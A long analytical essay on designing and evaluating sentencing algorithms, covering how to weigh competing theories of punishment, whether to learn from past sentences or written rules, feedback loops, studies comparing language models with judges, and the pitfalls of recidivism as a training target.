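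The slope is zero at the lowest point, so 0.45(*s* − 30) + 0.30(*s* − 180) + 0.25(*s* − 135) = 0. Because the probabilities add up to one, *s* is the weighted average, 101.25.

If every day of error is equally bad, the best sentence is 135 days. Between 30 and 135 days, each extra day increases the error if the 30-day theory is true, which has a 45% chance, and reduces it if either of the others is true, which has a 55% chance. The program should therefore keep adding days until it reaches 135, when the chance that another day increases the error rises to 70%.

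Finally, if each day of over-punishment counts three times as much as a day of under-punishment, the first day beyond 30 adds 3 × 0.45 = 1.35 to the expected loss and subtracts only 0.55, so the program stops at 30 days. It would stop there for any ratio above 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.22, so even a mild preference for leniency shortens the sentence by 105 days.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that the best forecast is the mean under squared error and the median under absolute error. Penalising errors in one direction more heavily makes the best forecast a different quantile, a value with some other share of the probability below it. Penalising over-punishment three times as heavily as under-punishment gives the 25% quantile, which here is 30 days.

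Thomsen writes that the simple average presupposes that all theories value deviations "linearly and equally". In fact, linear penalties would make 135 days the best sentence, and the simple average is best only if the penalties are squared. He also says that many theories treat large errors as disproportionately bad and over-punishment as worse than under-punishment, so a proper ensemble would need a separate penalty function for each theory. If the penalty under all three theories were the squared error, tripled for over-punishment, the best sentence would be 67.5 days.

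The penalty for error can also decide which of two programs is better. Ryberg (2024), in *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, imagines one program that gives three offenders 3, 6 and 8 months, and another that gives them 4, 3 and 9, where every sentence is too long. He knows of no guidance from modern retributivists on how to compare the two. If each offender deserved two months, the first program's sentences are 11 months too long in total and the second's are 10. The second program is therefore better if every excess month counts equally, but the first is better if the errors are squared, because its total is then 53 and the second's is 54.

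### Whether theories of punishment can be averaged

Expected choiceworthiness requires scores in a common unit, so that a program can add them together. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) points out that if one theory's scores are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second will get far too much weight. Penal theories differ even more, because the incapacitation formula gives a value in pounds and the desert formula gives a distance in months. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) also allows for theories that only rank the options, with no measure of how much better one is than another.

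Even with a shared unit, a theory on which the stakes are very high can dominate the decision. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) is about this problem. In the three-theory ensemble, suppose each day of error is three times as bad on the 180-day theory as on either of the other two. The best sentence is then 180 days, although the designers give that theory only a 30% chance of being true.

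Thomsen thinks sentencing suits an ensemble because sentences lie, at least in theory, on a continuous scale of severity. A program can therefore combine recommended sentences without comparing the theories' underlying scores. This answers only part of the objection, because the number of days by which a sentence is wrong doesn't measure how bad the error is. It also helps less when experts disagree about the type of punishment. Ryberg (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Assessment of Sentencing Algorithms*, notes that some would use prison where others would use an alternative. Converting supervision into days of prison would make averaging possible, but somebody would have to choose the conversion rate.

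*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* develops another reply, which is to combine theories as a society combines its members' interests. A simple way to do this is a vote in which each theory gets votes in proportion to its probability and is assumed to favour sentences closer to its own. In the ensemble, 135 days beats 30 by 55 votes to 45 and beats 180 by 70 to 30. No theory can win just by raising the stakes. In *Hedging*, however, the same vote selects S1 by 55 to 45, although S1 may be morally horrendous. Rescaling each theory's scores to run from 0 for its worse option to 1 for its better one gives the same result. The designer has to choose between a rule that ignores stakes, and so cannot hedge against a terrible wrong, and one that counts them, and so leaves room for fanaticism.

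*The probabilities have no agreed source.* No experiment measures the chance that retributivism is true, and small changes in the probabilities can greatly change the sentence. If every day of error is equally bad, raising the 30-day theory's chance from 45% to 51% and reducing the others in proportion cuts the sentence from 135 days to 30. The weighted average falls only from 101 days to about 93. Thomsen replies that human sentencing faces the same disagreement. A judge who follows one theory acts as if it were certain. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks judges avoid the problem, but it doesn't supply the probabilities. A designer can at least try a range of them to see which sentences depend on the choice.

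Thomas Douglas has proposed judging sentencing programs by how close their recommendations come to the mean or median sentence that experts with different views of punishment would choose. Ryberg replies with an example in which a consequentialist believes the right sentence for a crime is one year and a retributivist believes it is three. The mean is two years, which both think is wrong. It is hard to see why a program that recommends two years would be closer to the right answer than one that recommends one or three.

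Douglas offers his test only as a rule of thumb, and a sentence can be a sensible choice under uncertainty even if no theory recommends it. A doctor who cannot tell which of two illnesses a patient has may reasonably prescribe a drug that is second-best for each. Whether two years is a sensible choice depends on how bad each possible error is. Suppose the experts are equally likely to be right. Two years is then wrong by one year whichever expert is right, while one year or three has an even chance of being exactly right or wrong by two years. The expected error is one year in every case, so two years is better only if an error of two years is more than twice as bad as an error of one. If over-punishment is worse than under-punishment, and the harm of each grows in proportion to the size of the error, one year is best.

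Ryberg's most serious objection is that the experts may have no figures to average. Consequentialists often lack the evidence to choose between six months and seven, and retributivists have not worked out how severe punishments should be. An ensemble can combine figures such as 30, 180 and 135 days only if the experts can supply them.

### Who should set the weights

Some numbers in these formulas are estimates of fact, such as how much crime a month in prison prevents, and researchers are the right people to supply them. But the weights are value judgements that criminology cannot settle, such as how many pounds' worth of prevented burglary would justify an undeserved month in prison.

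Judges could choose the weights case by case, but that would bring back the problem of the bank teller. Slobogin's parole boards would have less freedom, because they would weigh only preventive aims, within limits based on desert.

A panel of experts would be more consistent, but its membership might determine the result. According to Ryberg, penal theorists agree to a remarkable extent that many offenders receive much too severe sentences. Andreas von Hirsch, a leading theorist of desert, has argued that even the most serious crimes should seldom lead to more than five years in prison. Ryberg thinks very few decision-makers would accept a program that followed von Hirsch's view.

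The public could provide the weights through surveys. *A Truce in Criminal Law's Distributive Principle Wars?* argues for sentencing by the community's shared judgements of justice, or "empirical desert", on the grounds that people are more likely to support and obey a system they see as just, and to resist one that conflicts with their principles. It also suggests that these judgements may be the best practical approximation of what offenders truly deserve. That is plausible for judgements about which of two crimes is worse, but less so for the absolute length of sentences, since people's answers may partly reflect the sentences they are used to.

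A legislature has the strongest claim to choose the weights, because voters can remove its members. It would have to stop listing purposes without ranking them, as legislatures usually do. A sentencing commission could help by calculating the sentences each set of weights would produce in a large sample of ordinary cases. Legislators who saw the table for A and B would at least know that B would go free at a price of £1,000.

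### The penal populism objection

Thomsen supports automated sentencing in principle but fears what politicians would do with it. His argument has these steps:

1. Over recent decades, penal policy has generally become more and more severe.
2. An important cause is penal populism, the political use of appeals to uninformed punitive attitudes among the public.
3. Judges use their discretion to soften the severity that politicians demand.
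4. The same politics would shape a sentencing program, so its theory of just punishment would probably be at least as harsh as the present system's.
5. Judges would no longer be able to soften the results.
6. Present sentences are already too severe.
7. So automated sentences would be further from the just sentence than judges' sentences are.

Suppose the law calls for 30 months for a burglary that deserves 18, and judges usually give 24. A program that applied the law perfectly, without making it any harsher, would be more consistent than the judges, but its sentence would be 12 months longer than deserved instead of the usual 6.

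Thomsen compares society to Professor Procrastinate, a character in a philosophical example. She ought to agree to review a paper and do it on time, but she knows that if she agrees she will finish late, so it may be better for her to decline. Similarly, a society that expects to build a harsh program may be obliged not to build any, even though a good one would be an improvement. Thomsen doesn't claim that the first three steps are true everywhere.

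The claims about severity and its political causes are well supported in the United States. Bagaric and Wolf (2018), in *Sentencing by Computer*, report that the country imprisoned nearly 700 people per 100,000, more than five times the average rate in other developed countries. A 2012 study found that the average prison term had risen by 36% since 1990. Bagaric and Wolf blame "tough on crime" politics and the sentencing grids that often came with it. The trend is not universal, since England recently introduced a presumption in favour of suspending short prison terms.

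The history of sentencing grids also gives some support to the fear about automation. American legislatures reduced judges' discretion, and prison terms grew longer. The same politics could have caused both changes, however, so the history does not show how much the loss of discretion contributed. Bagaric and Wolf are more hopeful because the move to grids led to a rethinking of the aims of sentencing. They expect that a move to computers could do the same, this time with more attention to evidence and proportionality. That rethinking would not necessarily favour shorter sentences.

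There is less evidence that judges soften political severity. After the Supreme Court made the federal guidelines optional, judges began to depart from them more often. Bagaric and Wolf report that 46% of federal sentences fell within the guideline range in 2014, 47% in 2015 and 49% in 2016. The rest fell outside it, so judges do not simply apply the guidelines. But these figures do not separate sentences above the range from those below it, or reductions that prosecutors requested from those that judges made on their own. Individual judges can also be harsher than the parties in front of them. In Paul Zilly's case, the judge rejected the year in jail that the two sides had agreed on and imposed two years in prison.

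A jurisdiction could test the claim before automating anything by comparing the sentences its judges pass with those its guidelines recommend for the same cases. If judges usually go lower, a program that followed the guidelines exactly would make sentences longer. Letting judges go below the program's sentence but not above it would preserve some of the leniency, though sentencing would be less automatic. If judges go higher as often as they go lower, and by as much, removing their discretion would not raise the average sentence. The objection would then depend on whether politicians would give the program a harsher theory of punishment than the one already in the law.

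## Taking the target from written rules or from past sentences

Even if a legislature settled the aims of punishment and their weights, a program would still need a target in each case, which is the sentence it should get as close to as possible. Designers can write down which facts count and by how much, and let the program work out the sentence, or they can give it thousands of old cases and have it learn how judges sentenced them.

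### Writing the factors and weights by hand

Bagaric and Wolf prefer written rules. They would build a fixed set of aggravating and mitigating factors into the program, along with the weight each factor carries in given circumstances. They think sentencing suits a computer better than most of a judge's work. The court has already established the facts before sentencing, so nobody has to decide whether a witness is lying. In much of the United States, the penalty also already comes largely from a calculation.

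Nineteen American jurisdictions have extensive guideline systems, generally with a grid that combines the seriousness of the crime with the offender's record. At level 15 of the federal grid, the range is 18 to 24 months for a first-time offender and 41 to 51 months for someone with at least 13 criminal history points, so a bad record roughly doubles the sentence. Bagaric has argued elsewhere that earlier convictions should count for less, and their current weight can at least be read from a grid.

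An invented scheme shows how a program of this kind would sentence A and B. Burglary starts at 18 months. Committing it at night adds four months and an earlier conviction for theft adds two, so B gets 24 months. The same additions apply to A, but being under 21 takes off six months, so he gets 18. These match the sentences the two men deserve on the earlier figures only because the weights were chosen to produce them.

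The designer still has to decide whether youth reduces a sentence by six months or by 25%. Both rules give the same result for this burglary. For a robbery that would otherwise carry 96 months, A's age would reduce the sentence by six months under the first rule and 24 months under the second.

Some factors have no fixed weight. The mathematics magazine Plus gives the example of intoxication, which courts usually treat as aggravating but which can also make an offender less responsible. A program could distinguish a man who drank to build up his courage from one whose drink was spiked, but it would need an extra rule to do so. Any factor may change the weight of any other, so 20 yes-or-no factors give 190 pairs to check, in addition to combinations of three or more.

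Plus also describes a case in which the Crown Court imposed a three-year community order with mental health treatment, and the Court of Appeal replaced it with five years in prison. The judges disagreed about what the sentence should achieve. A study group called Maths for Justice found no ready way to put fairness into a form an algorithm could use.

Bagaric and Wolf accept that a program may fail to capture what experienced judges know and so produce sentences that are too harsh or too soft, but they believe careful design can overcome this. Their case is stronger on transparency. If B thinks two months is too much for a theft he committed long ago, he knows which line of the program to challenge. Written rules can also depart from past practice, as the reforms Bagaric and Wolf hope for would require. They think a program would improve sentencing under the present law too.

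### Predicting what judges would do

Chiao's *Predicting Proportionality* proposes a program that would predict what sentence a judge in the jurisdiction would consider proportionate for the case. It would not forecast the offender's behaviour, so A's 50% chance of rearrest would affect his sentence only to the extent that judges take such risks into account. The prediction would be advisory. Chiao does not propose a particular algorithm, but he would find it surprising, and rather disturbing, if the facts of cases had no useful correlation with the sentences.

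Taking the target from past sentences is attractive partly because nobody has to rank the purposes of punishment first. Judges have already combined those purposes in some way in each sentence they passed, and the program would reproduce the combination without anyone having to state it. One judge's peculiarities would also have little influence on a prediction drawn from many judges' sentences.

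Chiao thinks a program that predicts sentences from past cases need not do injustice in individual cases, despite the obvious worry that it treats B as an average burglar and ignores what is particular about him. He thinks his proposal is consistent even with moral particularism, which denies that general principles determine what is right. Particularists usually add that a fact can count in favour of something in one case and against it in another, as drunkenness can in sentencing. This is awkward for Bagaric and Wolf, whose method adds up aggravating and mitigating factors, but a predictive program does not need a weight for drunkenness that applies in every case. If judges have treated it as aggravating in street fights and mitigating when somebody spiked the offender's drink, the program can learn both patterns.

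Chiao also discusses supervenience, the principle that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some ordinary fact. If A deserves a lighter sentence than B, something about A or his burglary must differ, and a program could in principle take account of it. Anyone else who committed a similar crime in similar circumstances would get the same sentence.

As Chiao notes, the principle does not imply that any pattern links the facts to the right sentences. The relevant fact must also appear in the case records often enough for a program to learn from it. If B broke into the house because someone had kidnapped his daughter and demanded the contents of the safe, past burglaries would be little help. Somebody would have to stay alert for such situations. Chiao calls them "broken leg" cases, after an old example in which a man's habits are a good guide to whether he will go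 to the cinema, until he breaks his leg.

### How designers train and score prediction models

In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a system that learns from past sentences. Their main dataset contains 82,138 Chinese criminal cases, each with a description of the facts and the prison term the court imposed. They use 80% of the cases for training, 10% for adjusting the system and 10% for the final test.

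In one example, a man called Deng took 50,000 yuan from a victim by pretending to own timber that was for sale. Chinese law sets three to ten years for fraud involving a "huge" amount, and the rules in Hunan province count 50,000 yuan as huge. Deng confessed and repaid the victim, who forgave him, and the court gave him three years. The system receives only the facts and has to predict the three-year sentence.

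It does this with a small language model that lists the sentencing factors it finds in the facts. When it lacks information, it can search a collection of statutes, guidelines, precedents and legal books. Then it gives a prison term. Chen and colleagues train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, each answer receives a score, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is

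*R = (1 − λ) × O + λ × P*

*O* is 1 if the predicted term falls in the same band as the real sentence and 0 otherwise. There are ten bands, from "six months or less" to "more than ten years". *P* is a score between 0 and 1 that a second language model gives to the list of factors, and *λ* sets how much that score counts.

The objective function, *R*, does not measure whether the sentence was just. If the guidelines point to four years and the judge gave two, *O* is 1 only for an answer close to two years. The system uses written rules, as Bagaric and Wolf would want, but it takes its target from past sentences.

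The bands also weigh errors oddly. If the judge gave eight months, predictions of ten months and ten years both get no credit. If the judge gave 15 years, a prediction of 11 years gets full credit.

A designer whose program imitates judges must still choose a penalty for error, because the penalty affects which sentence is the best prediction when judges disagree. Suppose courts have sentenced ten burglars exactly like B. Four got 12 months, three got 24 and three got 36. The mean is 22.8 months and the median is 24, but the most common sentence is 12. A program scored only on whether it picks the right band should therefore answer 12 months, which is half of what B deserves.

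The older methods that Chen and colleagues tested for comparison put between 36% and 42% of cases in the right band. One, which uses only the words in the description and how often they appear, scored 42.1%. BERT, a neural network that also uses context, scored 42.3%. A large general-purpose language model not trained on these cases scored 38%, and a small one scored 11%. Chen and colleagues report that their own system improves significantly on earlier methods, all of which they consider unsatisfactory.

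Overall accuracy overstates how well these programs perform, because some bands contain far more cases than others. When every band counts equally, BERT's score drops to 23.5%, compared with 10% for a program that gave every defendant the same sentence.

Chen and colleagues also excluded death sentences, life imprisonment, cases with more than one charge, and cases in which the court imposed no prison term. These exclusions make the task more uniform and follow earlier research, so they are reasonable for comparing methods. But the training data then has no examples of a court deciding against prison, so a program cannot learn from it when to make that decision, which may matter most for a first-time thief.

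### When past sentences were too long

Suppose courts have been giving burglars sentences a third longer than they deserve, so that men like A get 24 months instead of 18, and men like B get 32 instead of 24. A program trained on those cases will learn to give 24 and 32. More data and better methods will make it more accurate at predicting the sentences courts give, but those sentences will still be too long.

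A program trained on past sentences learns to be as severe as the courts that imposed them. Bagaric and Wolf report that about 50 of every 100,000 people in the United States are serving life terms, roughly the overall imprisonment rate of Finland, Sweden and Denmark taken together. Designers could train one program on American sentences and another on Danish ones, and the two could predict their own countries' courts equally well. They would give the same offender very different terms, and their accuracy scores would be no reason to prefer either. A defender of censure might reply that both programs could be right, since how much censure a sentence expresses depends on what other offenders in that country get. Anyone who thinks an offender deserves a particular amount of punishment must conclude that at least one of the programs is wrong.

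Chiao has argued elsewhere that we should compare a sentencing program with the courts as they were before it, not with an ideal that nobody has achieved. If the average judge would give B 32 months anyway, a program that gives him 32 has not made him worse off. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter in the same book, accepts that gradual improvements on present practice can be worthwhile, but objects that we cannot call a change an improvement without knowing the ideal it should approach. This is a good objection about sentence length. Cutting B's sentence to 28 months would be an improvement only if he deserves less than the courts now give him, and past sentences can't establish that.

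Designers could correct the data before training, most simply by multiplying every past sentence by the same number. In this example, multiplying by three-quarters would work, since it turns 24 months into 18 and 32 into 24. However, anyone who knows that three-quarters is the right number has already solved the problem of absolute severity. Courts may also be much too harsh on drug offences and about right on fraud, in which case each offence needs its own correction. Designers who supply all these numbers are again writing rules by hand, in a form that is harder to read.

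Designers could correct particular mistakes with less theory. If experiments showed that judges add two months when the prosecutor opens by demanding an excessive sentence, designers could subtract two months from the sentences in those cases. This works for an error with a known and measurable cause, but it doesn't correct a general harshness that every judge shares.

Chiao wants to predict the sentences judges would regard as proportionate, which are not always the ones they imposed. A judge bound by a mandatory minimum may have to pass a ten-year sentence while believing that six years would be enough. To pursue Chiao's target, designers could ask judges what sentence they would consider proportionate in each case and train the program on the answers. That would remove the severity that legislatures forced on the courts, although judges who have spent their careers passing long sentences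 may have come to see them as normal.

### Training on sentences that the machine influenced

A program that learns from judges changes what later programs can learn once judges start to use it. Suppose it recommends 24 months for burglaries like B's because that was last year's average. Opinion among judges then shifts, and those who decide for themselves now give 18. If 90% of judges follow the recommendation and the other 10% decide for themselves, this year's average is

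0.9 × 24 + 0.1 × 18 = 23.4 months.

Next year the designers retrain the program on the new cases, and it recommends 23.4 months. The gap between the recommendation and the judges' own view shrinks by a tenth each year, so after five years the program still recommends about 21.5 months. Without the program, the average sentence would have fallen to 18 months at once. If every judge followed the program, it would keep recommending 24 months, however much the judges' views had changed.

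Sentences could also drift upward. Judges may be more willing to go above a recommendation than below it, because a lenient sentence that goes wrong tends to attract more criticism than a harsh one. If a tenth of judges add five months and the rest follow the program, the average rises by half a month a year. After ten years the recommendation would be 29 months, even though no judge or legislator had decided to make burglary sentences longer.

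The program would meanwhile appear to get better, because the share of sentences matching its recommendations would measure how closely judges follow it. If judges follow it in nine cases out of ten, at least 90% of new sentences will match, even if it matched only 42% of the sentences that judges chose without it.

Courts could reduce the problem by having judges write down a sentence before they see the recommendation, at least in a random sample of cases. The designers would then train and test the program only on those sentences. Hand-written weights avoid the loop because they do not adjust themselves, but they can go out of date and stay that way until somebody amends them.

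### Telling whether a machine sentences better than a judge

Correcting a program only helps if somebody can recognise a better sentence. Ryberg asks how anyone could do this. He sets aside cost, secrecy and discrimination to look only at the sentences, and considers two tests.

On the simpler test, a machine is good enough to replace a judge if it gives the sentences the judge would have given. In practice, judges disagree, so a machine that matched one would often contradict another. Ryberg's main objection is that the test assumes judges are always right. He imagines a judge who gives eight months because of a bias and would have given six without it. A machine that gives six fails the test, even though it avoids the judge's mistake. People who build programs to read medical scans want them to outperform radiologists, and Ryberg thinks a similar aim makes sense for sentencing.

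Researchers often test models by comparing their output with human decisions. *Comparing AI and Human judges*, a pilot study, found a strong correlation between the sentences that language models predicted and those that courts had passed. Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so a program that doubled every sentence would still get a perfect score. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* compared Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 Israeli cases and found that the models agreed with the humans 56% to 68% of the time. The models consistently leaned towards rehabilitation, which the researchers describe as a bias. Whether it is a fault depends on how much rehabilitation ought to count in parole, which can't be determined by comparing the models with human decisions.

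Ryberg's other test is whether the machine's sentences are preferable according to the best ethical theory of punishment. He grants that this sounds almost like a truism. But philosophers do not agree on which theory is best, and the theories lack the exact figures that an ensemble would also need. Some retributivists have proposed "anchor theories", which link a ranking of crimes to a ranking of punishments, but none has consensus support, and they usually give only an outline. If a judge gives eight months and a machine gives six, with no bias on either side, current theories cannot show which is closer to the right sentence.

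The difficulty of comparison that Ryberg describes concerns programs that are good enough to take seriously. Anyone can reject a program that gives every tenth thief a life sentence. The difficulty remains even if the judge makes the final decision, because someone still has to determine whether judges sentence better with the program's advice than without it. A trial period would not help, because the court would end up with two sets of sentences and no agreed way to choose between them.

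Some useful comparisons between judges and machines do not require knowing exactly how much punishment an offender deserves. Theories of desert agree that the less blameworthy of two people who committed the same crime should not serve longer. Researchers could therefore give the same pairs of cases to judges and to a machine, and count how often each gets the order wrong. They could also change a detail that is irrelevant on every theory, such as the offender's name, and see whether the sentence changes. A machine that beat judges on both tests would have a real advantage, but it could still give everyone twice the sentence they deserve, so Ryberg's doubt about severity remains.

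### Three language models and 123 retired judges

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), forthcoming in *Justice Quarterly*, compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges. Both groups sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers gave the models the task alone, with worked examples, or with an instruction to reason step by step.

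The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. The researchers measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, but acknowledged that nobody knows the correct one. Every model was closer to that average than the judges were. The researchers conclude that properly prompted language models can sentence more accurately than human judges.

A card listing only the judges' average sentence for the rape and their average for the violence would have perfect accuracy, because it would never depart from the benchmark. It would also show no disparity, because it would give the same answer every time. By these measures it would beat all three models and nearly all the judges, even though it could not respond to the facts of a case.

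The judges, on the other hand, could hardly do well, because their distance from their own average measures how much they disagree with each other. Unless they all give the same sentence, that distance is greater than zero, even if some of them are exactly right.

The researchers regard the average as a minimal standard, and argue that a model that comes closer to it than the judges do is also closer to any plausible correct sentence. An invented example shows that this does not follow. Five judges give B 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36 months. The average sentence is 24 months, and the judges differ from it by 7.2 months on average. A machine that always gives 30 months differs from it by six, so it beats the judges on the study's measure. The table shows how many months the judges and the machine would each be from the correct sentence, for different possible correct sentences.

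| Correct sentence | Judges, on average | Card that gives 24 | Machine that gives 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| 18 | 8.4 | 6 | 12 |
| 24 | 7.2 | 0 | 6 |
| 30 | 8.4 | 6 | 0 |

The machine is closer than the judges to the correct sentence if that sentence is longer than 22.5 months, and further away if it is shorter. Many penal theorists think courts punish too much. Anyone who agrees with them should expect the machine to be worse than the judges, even though it passes the study's test.

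The researchers' argument does hold for the card. Whatever the correct sentence is, the average of the judges' sentences cannot be further from it than the judges are on average, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. If B deserves 12 months, no judge has been too lenient, so no errors offset each other and the card is exactly as wrong as the judges are on average. A model whose sentences are almost identical to the judges' average would share most of this advantage, but being closer to that average than a typical judge is not enough.

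The worked examples in some of the prompts could also influence the result. If they include sentences from the same courts, they show roughly what those courts usually give, and a model that follows them will produce sentences close to the judges' average, whether or not that average is just.

Two cases are also too few to show how a model responds to facts. If the rapist in the story had been 19, or had pleaded guilty, most judges would have changed their sentence, but the card would have stayed the same. A study that tests only the original two stories could not detect this difference.

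## Recidivism as the quantity to be minimised

Designers who distrust past sentences can base the objective on what offenders did afterwards. A program could choose whichever permitted sentence gives the lowest chance of rearrest within two years. This objective is appealing because arrest records are plentiful and people with very different theories of punishment all want less crime. But an arrest record depends on victims, police and prosecutors as well as on the offender.

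### From a harm to an entry in a database

A sentence should prevent harm, but a program that minimises recidivism targets reoffending instead. Doleac (2023), in *Encouraging Desistance from Crime*, notes that many criminologists use "recidivism" for any reoffending at all and "desistance" for a fall in how often or how seriously someone offends. Suppose a treatment course turns a man who burgled ten houses a year into one who shoplifts once. He does much less harm, but he is still a recidivist, so the program would record no improvement.

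The police never learn of many offences. An insured householder has a reason to report a burglary, while a woman who lives with the man who hit her may have strong reasons to stay silent. Drug possession usually has no victim to report it, so the number of recorded possession offences depends largely on whom the police choose to search.

Police solve only some of the crimes they hear about, and they solve a larger share in some places than in others. Suppose two men each commit four burglaries in two years, and each burglary has a 10% chance of leading to an arrest in the first man's district and a 20% chance in the second's. The chance of at least one arrest is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, for the first man and 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, for the second. A risk assessment tool that forecast these arrests accurately would rate the second man as far more dangerous, though both did the same thing. If every burglary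 had the same 10% chance of leading to an arrest, arrests would understate burglary but still rank offenders in roughly the right order.

Because some arrests are mistakes, Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, count a new charge only if it ends in a conviction within a set period. This excludes people who did nothing, but also guilty people whose cases collapsed. Humphries, Ouss and colleagues (2025), in *Conviction, Incarceration, and Recidivism*, cite research in which a witness's appearance in court was by far the best predictor of conviction. They add that prosecutors may be more likely to pursue charges against someone with a recent conviction, so two people can do the same thing and only the one with a record be convicted.

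Someone also has to decide which events the database will count as recidivism. Jordan, Karger and Neal (2023), in *Heterogeneous Impacts of Sentencing Decisions*, count a court appearance on a new felony charge (a felony is a serious crime under American law). They exclude technical violations, which are breaches of parole or probation conditions, such as a missed appointment. Probation staff had told them that a violation without a new charge was not evidence of new crime. The measured rate also depends on the length of the follow-up. Humphries and colleagues quote official figures that police rearrested 44% of the people who left American prisons in 2005 within a year of release, and 83% within nine years.

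Recidivism data can also contain plain errors. ProPublica, an American news organisation, published a dataset of defendants from Broward County, Florida, that many researchers have since used. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in applying the two-year cut-off had left too many recidivists in the dataset. Correcting it lowers the two-year recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

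Proxies fail in similar ways outside the courts. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes a widely used healthcare algorithm that identified high-need patients using the cost of their care as a proxy. It favoured white patients over Black patients, and fewer Black patients got the support they needed. Cost measures the care people receive, which can be much less than they need, just as arrests measure what the police do about crime.

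### Outcomes that imprisonment hides

If the court sends an offender to prison for two years, he cannot burgle houses in that time, and nobody will find out whether he would have done so on a community sentence. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the court's decisions select which outcomes anyone can record.

Suppose judges sentence 100 burglars who look exactly like A in the database. The judges imprison the 40 who seem most dangerous, based on things the database omits, such as how each man behaved in court. Police rearrest 24 of the 60 who stay free. If the other 40 had also stayed free, police would have rearrested 26 of them, so the true rearrest rate for the whole group, if freed, is 50%. A designer who trains a program only on the 60 free men will estimate the rate at 40%. A designer who also includes the 40 prisoners, recorded as "not rearrested", will estimate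 it at 24%, and the program will treat A as almost as safe as B.

Following the prisoners after release doesn't supply the missing figure, because they are older by then and prison may have made them more or less likely to reoffend. If a court imprisons everyone with A's score, there will be no new cases that could show the 50% forecast was wrong. A court could test the forecast by releasing a few of these men at random, but it would have to justify that decision to the victims of any burglaries they committed and to the men it kept in prison for comparison.

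### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. A court or agency under pressure to reduce recorded recidivism could do so without preventing any harm.

The easiest way to lower measured recidivism is to change what gets counted. Police could warn former prisoners for minor offences rather than arrest them, or an agency could report convictions instead of arrests and follow people for one year rather than three.

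Courts can also lower the recidivism rate by convicting more people who are unlikely to reoffend. If police rearrest 50 of 100 convicted burglars, the rate is 50%. Suppose the courts also start convicting 100 first-time shoplifters, whom the police used to let off with a warning, and police later rearrest 10 of them. The rate falls to 60 out of 200, or 30%, although the police still rearrest the same 50 burglars.

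Probation officers could also lower measured recidivism by sending high-risk people back to prison for technical violations. Jordan and colleagues don't count a missed appointment as recidivism, and someone imprisoned for missing one has little chance to acquire a new charge. Their definition suits research into past cases, where nobody was trying to improve the figure, but it would be a bad target for a probation service.

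A program can lower measured recidivism in such ways without any bad motive. Suppose its objective is to minimise rearrests within two years of the day of sentence. A prison term of 24 months cuts burglar A's chance of rearrest from 50% to zero and burglar B's from 20% to zero. The program would recommend at least 24 months for every burglar, if the law allowed it, and measured rearrests would fall to zero. Counting from the day of release would fix this, but the measure would then ignore the crimes that prison prevents, and the program would score better by holding men until they are older and less likely to offend. A constraint based on desert would rule out the longest terms, though the program could still recommend the maximum permitted.

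Surveys that ask people about crimes they have suffered provide a partial check on arrest data, because arrest and charging practices do not affect the answers. If arrests fell while survey results held steady, that would suggest that crime itself had not fallen. However, the surveys cannot identify who committed each crime, so they can test a sentencing policy across a whole region but cannot provide a target for an individual case.

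### Risk and effect

Even perfect records of reoffending would not make a risk score the right quantity for choosing sentences, because the court needs the causal effect of each option. For a course of action *a*, compared with an alternative *a′*, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, write the average effect as

*E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a′)]*

where *Y(a)* is the outcome if the decision-maker takes action *a*, and *E* means the average expected value. A risk score gives at best one of these two terms.

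Suppose a court has one place on a drug treatment course and two candidates, A and B. The course would cut A's chance of rearrest from 50% to 48%, because his burglaries have little to do with drugs. It would cut B's from 20% to 10%, because he steals to pay for heroin. A court that ranks people by risk gives the place to A. Over 100 places, ranking by risk would prevent two rearrests if everyone chosen were like A, while giving the places to men like B would prevent ten.

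Ranking by risk works well if the people at highest risk also benefit most, as the evaluation of cognitive behavioural therapy mentioned earlier suggested they may. But someone has to establish this benefit separately for each course and for prison.

### Whether prison changes reoffending

Comparing prisoners with people on probation is a poor way to measure the effect of prison, because judges imprison the people they think more dangerous. The best recent studies use courts that assign cases to judges at random.

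Suppose a computer randomly divides cases between a judge who imprisons 60% of defendants and one who imprisons 40%. The two groups of defendants should otherwise be alike. If 46% of the first judge's defendants later face new charges and 48% of the second's do, then imprisoning an extra 20 people in every 100 has kept two of them from a new charge. Prison therefore cut their chance of a new charge by 2 ÷ 20, or 10 percentage points. That figure applies only to marginal cases, meaning defendants whom one judge would imprison and the other would not, and not to murderers, whom every judge imprisons.

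Jordan and colleagues applied this method to 70,581 felony cases filed in Chicago between 1990 and 2007. The sample included only male defendants and excluded the most serious violent crimes. A court computer program called the randomizer had allocated the cases. The researchers followed the defendants for seven years and, unlike earlier researchers, analysed first offenders and repeat offenders separately. For marginal first offenders, prison led to large and lasting reductions in new felony charges. For marginal repeat offenders, it reduced new charges only in the short run, which is consistent with their being locked up.

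In the Chicago study, the lasting benefit of prison was among first offenders. Repeat offenders usually get higher risk scores, so a program that allocated prison by risk would send more of them there. A program that allocated it by effect would imprison more first offenders, contrary to the usual leniency for a first offence and to most ideas of desert. Whether A and B would have counted as first offenders in Chicago depends on whether prosecutors had charged their earlier thefts as felonies. The study is a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, and other researchers have yet to show the same difference between first and repeat offenders elsewhere.

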